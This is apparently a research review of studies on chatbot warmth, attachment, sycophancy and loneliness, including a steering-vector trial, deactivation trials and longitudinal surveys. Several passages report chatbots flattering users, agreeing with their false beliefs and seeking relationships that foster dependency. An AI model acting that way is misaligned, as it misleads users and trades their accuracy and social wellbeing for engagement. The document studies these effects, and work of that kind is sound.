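The shift in self-descriptions after one conversation plainly doesn't repeat in full with every later one. If it did, anyone who confided in ChatGPT every evening would, in less than two weeks, describe themselves exactly as GPT-4o describes itself. Many of the participants had presumably used ChatGPT before the experiment, yet they still started about 21 points away from the AI on the average trait.

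A more moderate assumption is that each conversation closes 8.5% of the remaining gap. Half the gap would then be gone after eight conversations and 93% after thirty, which is hardly more believable. The Swiss students took a whole semester to move 12% of the way towards their groupmates' openness, so one nine-minute conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to move someone 8.5% of the way permanently.

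The most likely explanation is that much of any real shift fades. Li and colleagues describe it as a short-term state. They think it could persist and build up, because some studies of human conversation have found that shifts in self-concept carry over to later occasions. Their own study measured nothing after the final questionnaire.

The table shows that the accumulated shift depends greatly on how much of it fades between conversations. The third row assumes that half disappears before the next conversation, which is a guess.

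| Assumption | Shift after 1 conversation | After 12 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation adds the same amount | 1.8 points | 20.9 (gap closed) | 20.9 |
| Every conversation closes 8.5% of the remaining gap | 1.8 | 13.7 | 19.5 |
| The same, but half the shift fades in between | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The experiment with human partners doesn't help us choose between the rows. Its effect was larger over all conversations than after the first, but this may not reflect accumulation, because each conversation was with a new partner and the later ratings were probably steadier.

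If each conversation's effect fades, the total shift levels off after three or four conversations. A daily user would be about 3.3 points closer to the AI right after a chat and 1.6 points closer just before the next. Participants' ratings of a typical trait had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so these shifts correspond to a d of 0.07 to 0.14, close to the forecast of 0.12 for self-concept after a year. Someone who stopped chatting would return to their old self-description within about a week.

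## A month with a chatbot made more or less eager for a relationship

Unlike Li and colleagues, who gave everyone the same GPT-4o, Kirk and colleagues used five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, in their four-week randomised trial. They focused on how much people liked the chatbot, how attached they became to it, how they felt, and whether they came to believe that AI is conscious, rather than on personality traits.

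### How a steering vector sets the dose

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is writing a reply. With a well-chosen vector, this changes one feature of the reply, such as its warmth, and leaves most others alone:

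new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At λ = 1 they add all of it, at 0.5 they add half, and at −1 they subtract it. At 0 the model works as usual.

Kirk and colleagues found their vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. One was relationship-seeking, meaning it showed personality, humour or feeling, disclosed something about the AI, or signalled interest in a bond with the user. The other was formal and distant. The researchers then trained the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

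The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions about how warm to be, which users can talk a chatbot out of following. When asked for less warmth in simulated conversations, models with written instructions dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point, though this test used stronger steering (±1.5) than the trial did. A steered chatbot is therefore less likely to end up mirroring its user the way the chatbots in Xing and colleagues' simulations did.

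Besides changing the model's warmth, the vector changed its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report a similar link in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. When they trained chatbots to sound warmer, accuracy fell by as much as 30%, and the chatbots became 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be due to flattery.

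### The trial

The 2,028 British participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, 20 times in all, and 89% of them completed the study. Participants were randomly assigned a dose (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a conversation topic and a chatbot with or without memory. Half discussed emotional and personal matters and half discussed UK policy. Some had a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations, while others had one that started afresh each day.

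Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't assign people at random to one conversation or twenty. Differences between the two studies are therefore weaker evidence than differences within each.

The main comparison is between the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) and the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). Participants gave these ratings on scales from 0 to 100:

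| Rating | Warm minus cold, in points | Course over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | 7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Chatbot is likeable | 5.4 | Difference shrank |
| Chatbot is helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose with all versions, slightly faster with warm ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell with all versions, slightly faster with warm ones |
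| Chatbot is a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | 5.8 | Measured before and after |
| AI seems conscious | 11.0 | Measured once, at the end |
| AI really is conscious | 4.9 | Measured once, at the end |

The difference in engagingness shrank because ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points between the first session and the last, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, meaning that people were charmed at first and then got used to the chatbots. Habituation explains only the fall in the warm chatbots' ratings, which is about half of the change.

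If companies train chatbots on which replies people prefer after a single conversation, they measure the appeal of warmth when it is nearly three times as large as it will be a month later.

The moderately eager version, at λ = 0.5, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI company in future. The version at λ = 1 was less appealing. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to remember experiences it can't have had may have a similar effect.

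Many commercial models may be fairly close to the level of relationship-seeking that attracts users most. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of 0.28.

Memory of earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, though 84% of those whose chatbot had a memory thought it was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. Even without a memory, the warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones. Perhaps a friendly manner already gives people most of the feeling that the chatbot knows them.

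The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People who discussed emotional matters relied more on the chatbot than the policy group did, meaning they wanted to talk problems over with it between sessions and acted on what it told them. The difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet the emotional group rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful over the month.

### Liking and wanting

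Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep going. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues argue that something similar but milder happened in their trial. The warm versions became less engaging and people felt less understood by them, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. People's intention to seek AI company in future also rose more with the warm versions, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

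The averages fit this account, but there is another possible explanation. Even in the last session, participants found the warm versions 4 points more engaging than the cold ones, so those who spent a month with a warm version may want more AI company simply because they enjoyed it. The study also had no direct measure of how much people wanted to use the chatbot. If they wanted it more and more, they would come back more often or stay longer, but participants were paid to follow a fixed schedule.

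The researchers also looked at individuals, and sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month:

| | Sadness at ending rose | Sadness at ending fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

They treat the 23.4% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency. But sadness rose in 68.2% of all participants and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share with both would be

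0.682 × 0.425 = 29%

The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The method also counts only the direction of each trend, not its size, so a woman whose liking fell by one point while her sadness rose by one point is in the same group as someone who really is getting hooked.

The random assignment gives better evidence. The dependency pattern appeared in roughly 26% of people given a warm version and 21% of those given a cold one, a difference of about one person in every 20. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, the combination most like real companionship, one more person in every 12 showed the pattern than among people who discussed politics with a cold version. So warmth seems to make the pattern more common, although the pattern may mean very little for many of the people who show it.

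### Whether sadness at the end amounts to attachment

In psychology, attachment is a bond with four functions, so it means more than fondness or frequent use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists them: a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, relies on them for the security to explore the world, and feels distress when separated from them. A small child shows all four with a parent.

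Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment was what they call separation distress, the last of these. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The study's measure of reliance, which is close to seeking comfort, was only 2.7 points higher with the warm versions. The researchers did not measure whether the chatbot gave people the security to try new things.

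Sadness at the end of a study can also have other causes. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across the trial, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers estimated that it rose by about 1.5 points a week even with the cold versions, which they had designed to avoid a relationship. People may miss a daily routine or an easy way to earn money, as well as a chatbot.

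The difference of 6 points between the warm and cold versions is better evidence, because everyone lost the same routine and pay. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is common on such scales, the difference corresponds to a d of 0.20 to 0.24. But the reported trends imply that most of it was there early on, with a difference of about 5 points in the first week and 7 in the fourth. An attachment bond takes time to form, so the early difference may only mean that people were a little sorry to stop talking to a pleasant chatbot after five chats.

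A test of behaviour gave a mixed result. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, but 44% did it, compared with 28% of those who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. Politeness or curiosity may explain the 28%, and a bond may explain the other 16 points, though the two groups weren't randomly assigned.

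People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but they did not say it significantly more often to the warm versions as a whole than to the cold ones. They said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version, and 16% of those who did felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Kirk and colleagues suspect these people were curious how such a formal system would respond.

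Participants who already used AI heavily also reported 11.4 points more sadness than those who had rarely or never used it, almost twice the difference between the warm and cold versions. They didn't react more strongly to warmth, however. In 104 tests, the researchers found no group especially sensitive to a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics. If a survey finds strong attachment among frequent users, this could therefore reflect what they were like before they started using their chatbot.

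Dolan reports on a sceptical new review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They argue that researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for quite different experiences. The review isn't exhaustive, and the team no longer had the full records of its original literature search. If the 12 studies didn't measure attachment properly, they also provide little evidence about whether some users have it.

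Evidence on the other side comes from people who lost a chatbot they had chosen themselves. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed such loss, 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

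The updates reached many users at once, so selection doesn't explain why the tone of the forums changed when it did. But upset people are more likely to post, and some Replika subscribers were presumably angry at losing a feature they had paid for. De Freitas notes that Reddit users aren't typical and that the posts can't establish that users had a clinical condition.

De Freitas's work also suggests that the product matters. A summary from Harvard describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they answer at once, affirm their users and rarely reject them. In one of the studies it covers, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Far more people seek support from general assistants than from products like Replika, so such closeness is probably unusual. *Neuroticism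 predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study that attributed the bond more to habit and trust than to deep emotional connection. This would fit the sadness people felt at losing even a cold chatbot.

Addiction is a stronger claim than attachment, since it requires people to lose control of their use, neglect other parts of their lives, or carry on despite harm. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, as the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out. Reactions to Replika's update resembled withdrawal, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, but grief after a breakup does too. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or worried that they were. The posts fell into three main patterns: role play and fantasy worlds,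 emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. They give examples of what a serious problem can look like, but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

The average participant in the trial probably became mildly fond of a warm chatbot. Some people outside the trial seem to have formed much stronger bonds, which four weeks of short, scheduled chats were unlikely to produce.

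### Mood and psychosocial health

The warm versions improved people's mood in the moment. Participants felt 2.9 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, after adjusting for how they had felt beforehand. This advantage also shrank, from between 3 and 4 points at the start to about 2 at the end.

The better moods didn't lead to better emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires before and after the month and combined the answers into two scores. The emotional health score covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score covered loneliness and social connections. The differences between warm and cold versions were close to zero, at −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13).

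These intervals are narrow enough to make even a small benefit of d = 0.2 unlikely. However, they are for the difference between a warm chatbot and a cold one, which would be zero if both had helped or harmed users equally.

The topic of conversation had a small effect. After a month, emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations worse in people who had discussed emotional matters than in those who had discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group was 0.16 standard deviations better off and the emotional group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial.

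That conclusion depends on the comparison that wasn't randomised. The people who signed up for a month of daily chats might have improved by 0.1 standard deviations anyway, perhaps because they had more free time. In that case, the benefit of talking politics would shrink to 0.06, and the emotional conversations would have done slight harm. Ruling this out would require a randomly assigned group without a chatbot.

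### Changed beliefs about AI consciousness

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI seems conscious when people interact with it. They also used five items to ask whether AI actually is conscious, has emotions, is aware of itself, and feels pleasure and pain. All the questions were about AI in general, not just the participant's own chatbot.

Ratings on the first kind were 11 points higher after a month with a warm version than with a cold one, and ratings on the second kind were 4.9 points higher. Most participants still didn't believe that AI is conscious. For comparison, religious participants scored 3.9 points higher than secular ones on these beliefs, so a month of short chats made about as much difference as religion. Among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the difference a month later was 0.6 points and not significant.

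Fondness for the chatbot peaked at λ = 0.5, whereas the belief that AI really is conscious rose in roughly a straight line up to λ = 1. This pattern suggests that something other than fondness explains the belief, though with an effect this small, a slight curve might not show in the data. The warm versions expressed emotions and described experiences, more so at higher λ, and some participants may have come to believe a little of what they read. If so, the belief would depend on what the chatbot was trained to say about itself, and a friendly chatbot that plainly denied having feelings might not produce it.

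Of the trial's results, this one looks most like a lasting change in users' beliefs, because it extended beyond the chatbot they had used. But the trial had no later follow-up, so the belief may have faded once the conversations stopped.

### Traits, hours and the model

The trial can't show whether a relationship-seeking chatbot makes people more extraverted, more agreeable or less anxious by temperament. Attachment to a chatbot doesn't settle the question either, because someone can miss a chatbot badly and still be as shy as before, or pick up its cheerful way of describing things without missing it at all.

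The participants also spent little time with their chatbots: between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes in total, over twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Someone who chats for half an hour a day exceeds that within a week. Longer use could strengthen the attachment, or people could keep losing interest in the warm versions until they liked the cold ones just as much. At the observed pace, the preference for warm versions would have disappeared after only another two or three weeks.

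Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. They needed a model whose inner workings are public because steering requires access to its activations. They acknowledge that it was far smaller than the leading systems even then. Today's chatbots hold better conversations and may keep people interested for longer. They might also be more useful, which would add as much to the appeal of the cold versions as to that of the warm ones.

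## Daily chatbot use and mood: what randomised trials found

Kirk and colleagues' trial couldn't show whether people would be happier without a chatbot. To test that, researchers need to randomly assign some people to use no chatbot, or to use one less. Most such trials have focused on loneliness, the feeling of having less companionship than one wants. People can feel lonely in company or content alone, so researchers often also ask how much time they spend with others.

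The results seem to conflict. Chatbots made people lonelier in one trial, relieved their loneliness in another and made no detectable difference in others.

### A month of personal conversations in France

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which could include using AI. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, many times more than in any of the other trials.

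People in the chatbot group enjoyed their conversations. But by the end of the month they were lonelier and more depressed than the control group, and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in a trial this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), assumed that about 4,000 people in each group would finish. The smallest effect they could then reliably detect is

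d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / 4,000) ≈ 0.06

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with an 80% chance of finding a real effect. A measured difference as small as 0.045 would be statistically significant, although it would move an average person only from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 52nd. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a chatbot might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, and so leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out", which doesn't suggest a dramatic change.

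The effect on people who chatted every day may be larger than the difference between the groups. The researchers compared everyone they had asked to chat and everyone they hadn't, whether or not people did as they were asked. If the request led only half of the group to start chatting daily, a difference of 0.05 between the groups would mean an effect of about 0.10 on those people.

The plan makes the direction of the results more credible. Before the trial began, Fréget and his colleagues wrote down opposite predictions for both mood and social life. Chatting might help people sort out their worries or make them dwell on them, and it might encourage people to see others or take the place of seeing them. The researchers also chose their outcomes in advance and planned a correction for testing many of them. The results fit the pessimistic prediction for both mood and social life.

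It is less clear that the AI itself caused the harm. Someone who spends a few minutes on their worries every day for a month may become more aware of being lonely, whether they talk to ChatGPT or write in a notebook. A third group that kept a diary would have helped separate the effect of the AI from that of daily reflection. Greater awareness does not explain the extra dinners eaten alone as easily, although people who feel low may also turn down invitations.

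### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, in the control group, playing word games such as Wordle. Time-stamped screenshots from participants showed that they kept to the task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 people finished.

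The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score for belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or more. If Replika had raised loneliness by d = 0.10, the trial would have had roughly a one in ten chance of detecting it.

The Replika group did want company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game group 1.46, with a similar gap after two weeks. Daily chats may have made people want more company, or reminded them of what they lacked. However, the gap had gone by day 21, and the researchers made about 18 comparisons between the groups, of which one would probably be significant by chance.

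Participants' impressions of Replika's effects were a poor guide to their social health. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their social lives (a correlation of .71 on day 21), but they scored no better than others on the social health questionnaire.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

The psychologists Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues compared texting with a chatbot to texting with a person. Their trial, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, followed 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, the students texted with a chatbot called Sam, texted with another new student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had based Sam on findings about what makes people supportive.

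Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam's messages also expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But only the students who had texted with another student scored lower on a standard loneliness questionnaire on day 15 than before. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study.

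Ruo-Ning Li suggested to UBC Psychology that people can get a lot from a chatbot but never get to give anything back. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler one is that the human partners were potential friends. The pairs met in person at the start, according to Lila Metko's summary of the trial in the newsletter BrainPost. For someone who has just arrived at a university, knowing one more person on campus could matter more than anything in the messages.

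The trial is weaker evidence that Sam had no effect. With about 100 students in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.40 or more between Sam and the journal, so the chatbot could have made students slightly more or less lonely without the trial detecting it.

### When users decide how long to chat

Fang and colleagues had every participant use a chatbot, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

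Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so this result is not experimental evidence that heavy use is harmful. People who are lonely or bored may talk for longer.

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect, that lonelier people use it more (a correlation of .3), and that the questionnaire has a retest correlation of .75. When two people have the same starting score, the heavier user will then tend to be lonelier in reality. Under these assumptions, an analysis that adjusts for starting scores would still show people ending up 0.07 standard deviations lonelier for each standard deviation of extra use. With 981 participants,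 this false effect would be statistically significant. Starting scores also can't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup that leaves someone both lonelier and with more free time.

To measure the effect of extra chatting time, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking one group to chat for five minutes a day and another for 40. Surveys that follow people who chose their own level of use also have difficulty separating the effects of that use from the reasons people chose it, even when the surveys last a year.

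### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and another 319 to give them up for one day. All 625 participants had ChatGPT accounts at least a month old and used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

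The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations. A negative number means that the group that gave up AI for two weeks scored lower.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | 0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people met each day | 0.15 | Yes |
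| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 | No, but the gap grew during the trial |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

An effect of −0.10 moves an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. People who gave up AI were less lonely, but their emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly during the two weeks or afterwards.

The loneliness result is fragile. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, and the groups dropped out at different rates. By the main study's final survey, 14% of the people who had to abstain for two weeks had left, compared with 26% of the control group. This may be because they were paid $80 for the two weeks, while the control group was paid only $5.71 for abstaining for a single day. If the extra people who left the control group had become less lonely than those who stayed, the trial would exaggerate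 the benefit of giving up AI.

The extra dropouts amount to about 13.5% of the control participants who would have stayed if both groups had left at the same rate. To produce the whole effect, their change in loneliness would have to differ from everyone else's by

0.10 / 0.135 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations

That is a large difference to expect, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reanalysed the data with an adjustment for dropout. But a much smaller difference would make the result no longer significant.

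Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected this to make them feel closer to other people. The control group also gave up AI for a single day, which reduces this problem, but people who go two weeks without it probably expect a larger effect.

The lower loneliness two weeks later is puzzling, because people could use AI again by then. Those who had abstained for longer said they were using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps they had renewed friendships that lasted without further effort, or had learned to ask a colleague before turning to ChatGPT.

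The trial is better evidence about ordinary use of AI assistants than about AI companions, because few participants used AI mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who confide in a chatbot every night may be less willing to do that.

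### Less contact with other people

People became lonelier and saw less of others when the French trial added chatbot conversations, and the reverse happened when the American trial removed AI. A likely explanation is displacement, meaning that chatbots take up time or attention that would otherwise go to people.

Time alone can't account for much of it, since a short conversation a day doesn't prevent anyone from going out to dinner. But a man who has already told ChatGPT about his quarrel with his boss has less reason to ring his sister about it, and if he doesn't ring, she doesn't get the chance to invite him over. Fréget's suggestion about grievances would work differently, because a user may put off making up with a friend if a chatbot agrees that the friend behaved badly.

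AI can also replace contact that people don't usually think of as social. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, some participants who had given up AI asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. The researchers asked participants how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, participants mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, and in 9.2% they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change.

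Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by checking statistically whether people's social lives after one week accounted for how lonely they were at the end. More time spent socialising accounted for a fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and greater satisfaction with social contact for a fall of 0.054. These figures come from separate models and overlap, so they can't be added together. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to socialise, just as Fang and colleagues didn't assign minutes of use. People who were already becoming less lonely for another reason might have socialised more.

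The French trial can't establish the order of events either, because participants answered questions only at the beginning and end of the month. They may have seen less of their friends because they felt worse, rather than the other way round.

Some evidence counts against the idea that chatbots displace human contact. Guingrich and Graziano's participants wanted more company for two weeks, whereas we would expect them to want less if Replika had satisfied that need. People with few friends also have little contact to lose. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This might mean that chatbots help isolated people, but the participants may have joined when they were unusually lonely and would have felt less lonely later anyway.

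### Relief after a chat and mood a month later

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. In one of their experiments, people felt significantly less lonely after talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes, and the improvement was about as large as after talking to a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of one researcher's business school, a chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. The improvement was therefore not due only to passing the time or answering the same question twice.

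The researchers then asked people to talk to the empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and measured loneliness before and after each session. The relief recurred throughout the week. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary from the Thai business school Sasin, describes the relief as temporary unless people keep using the chatbot. In *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, the marketing researcher Erik Hermann also calls the finding evidence of momentary relief.

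A chatbot can relieve loneliness every day and still leave someone lonelier after a month. Here is an invented example, with loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before that day's chat | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 50 | 43 |
| Day 28 | 52 | 45 |

A researcher who compares loneliness scores before and after a chat will find a 7-point drop on both day 1 and day 28, but comparing the pre-chat scores from those two days will show a 2-point rise. With a standard deviation of 20 between people, that rise is an effect size (d) of 0.10. The user would notice the relief every evening, but probably not such a slow rise.

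The student trial fits this account, since Sam improved students' mood on the day but did not make them less lonely after two weeks. Kirk and colleagues' trial also fits, since warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation but not their emotional health over the month.

The timing of the measurements may also explain why a chatbot did as well as a person in De Freitas's experiment but worse in the student trial. In fifteen minutes, a stranger whom one will never meet again can offer little more than a good conversation, which a chatbot can also provide, but a fellow student can become a friend over two weeks.

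### How much the trials really disagree

The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in loneliness that each trial could reliably detect. This figure is based on the reported result for Zhao and colleagues, and on group sizes for the other trials. Adjusting for starting scores could make some of those figures about a third smaller.

| Trial | Dose and length | Comparison | Loneliness | Detectable d |
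|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | At least one personal chat a day, 28 days | Life as usual | Rose | 0.06 |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI for 14 days | No AI for one day | Fell by 0.10 without AI | 0.13 |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily chats, four weeks | Other voices or topics | No significant difference | 0.22 |
| Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues | Daily messages, 14 days | Journal or fellow student | Fell only with a fellow student | 0.40 |
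| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes a day, 21 days | Word games | No significant difference | 0.45 |

The two trials that could detect the smallest effects both linked AI use to more loneliness. An increase of 0.05 to 0.10 would be consistent with every row, because the other trials would probably have missed an increase that small.

A trial can also fail to detect an effect if the comparison activity has the same effect. If word games keep people away from their friends as much as Replika does, a trial that compares the two will show no difference, even if both make people lonelier. Fang and colleagues would have missed any effect that all their chatbots had in common. Only the French trial compared people who took up personal chats with people who went on with their lives, so it is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to start.

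Even the French trial's results may not apply to people who seek out an AI companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. They then assigned a partner at random, so only some people got the one they wanted. In these five-minute conversations, only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Trials in which everyone is asked to confide in a chatbot include many people who would rather not, so they could underestimate the benefits for people who want to.

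People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, carried out with OpenAI, and found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This shift doesn't necessarily mean that people see less of their friends, and the different topics in Fang and colleagues' trial had no significant effect on how much people socialised. But over a longer period it could make chatbots more likely to replace time with friends, because someone who starts with a chatbot when no friend is free may later turn to it first.

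These results suggest that over one year, usual mood is somewhat more likely to worsen slightly than to improve slightly, though the expected change is still well within the range of −0.2 to 0.2. The evidence is stronger for loneliness than for general mood, since people who gave up AI became less lonely but not noticeably happier.

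## Users followed for months without random assignment

None of the randomised trials of daily chatbot use lasted much longer than four weeks, but many people have had an AI companion for a year or more. Most of the evidence on longer periods comes from people who chose whether to use a chatbot, so existing differences between users and non-users may explain part of the results.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

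Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in 12 months. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, participants said how often they had used a chatbot for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% of participants in each survey had used a chatbot in this way. Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

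To find out which comes first, researchers can use a cross-lagged analysis. Take two surveys, one in January and one in May. The first step is to predict how isolated people feel in May from how isolated they felt in January. The second is to add their chatbot use in January and see whether the prediction improves:

isolation in May = a₁ + b₁ × isolation in January + c₁ × chatbot use in January + chance

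If two people felt equally isolated in January, but the one who used chatbots more feels more isolated in May, that counts towards a positive c₁. The third step is to swap the two variables:

chatbot use in May = a₂ + b₂ × chatbot use in January + c₂ × isolation in January + chance

A positive c₂ means that, among people who used chatbots equally in January, the more isolated ones used them more by May. The researchers then repeat this analysis for the later surveys and combine the results.

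The first equation has the same form as the one for the roommates Ana and Beth, with chatbot use in place of Beth's score. But people choose their own chatbots, whereas a housing office chose Ana's roommate.

Folk and Dunn got different results from their two measures:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
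| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change. Feelings of isolation change more easily, so a subtle effect would appear in them first.

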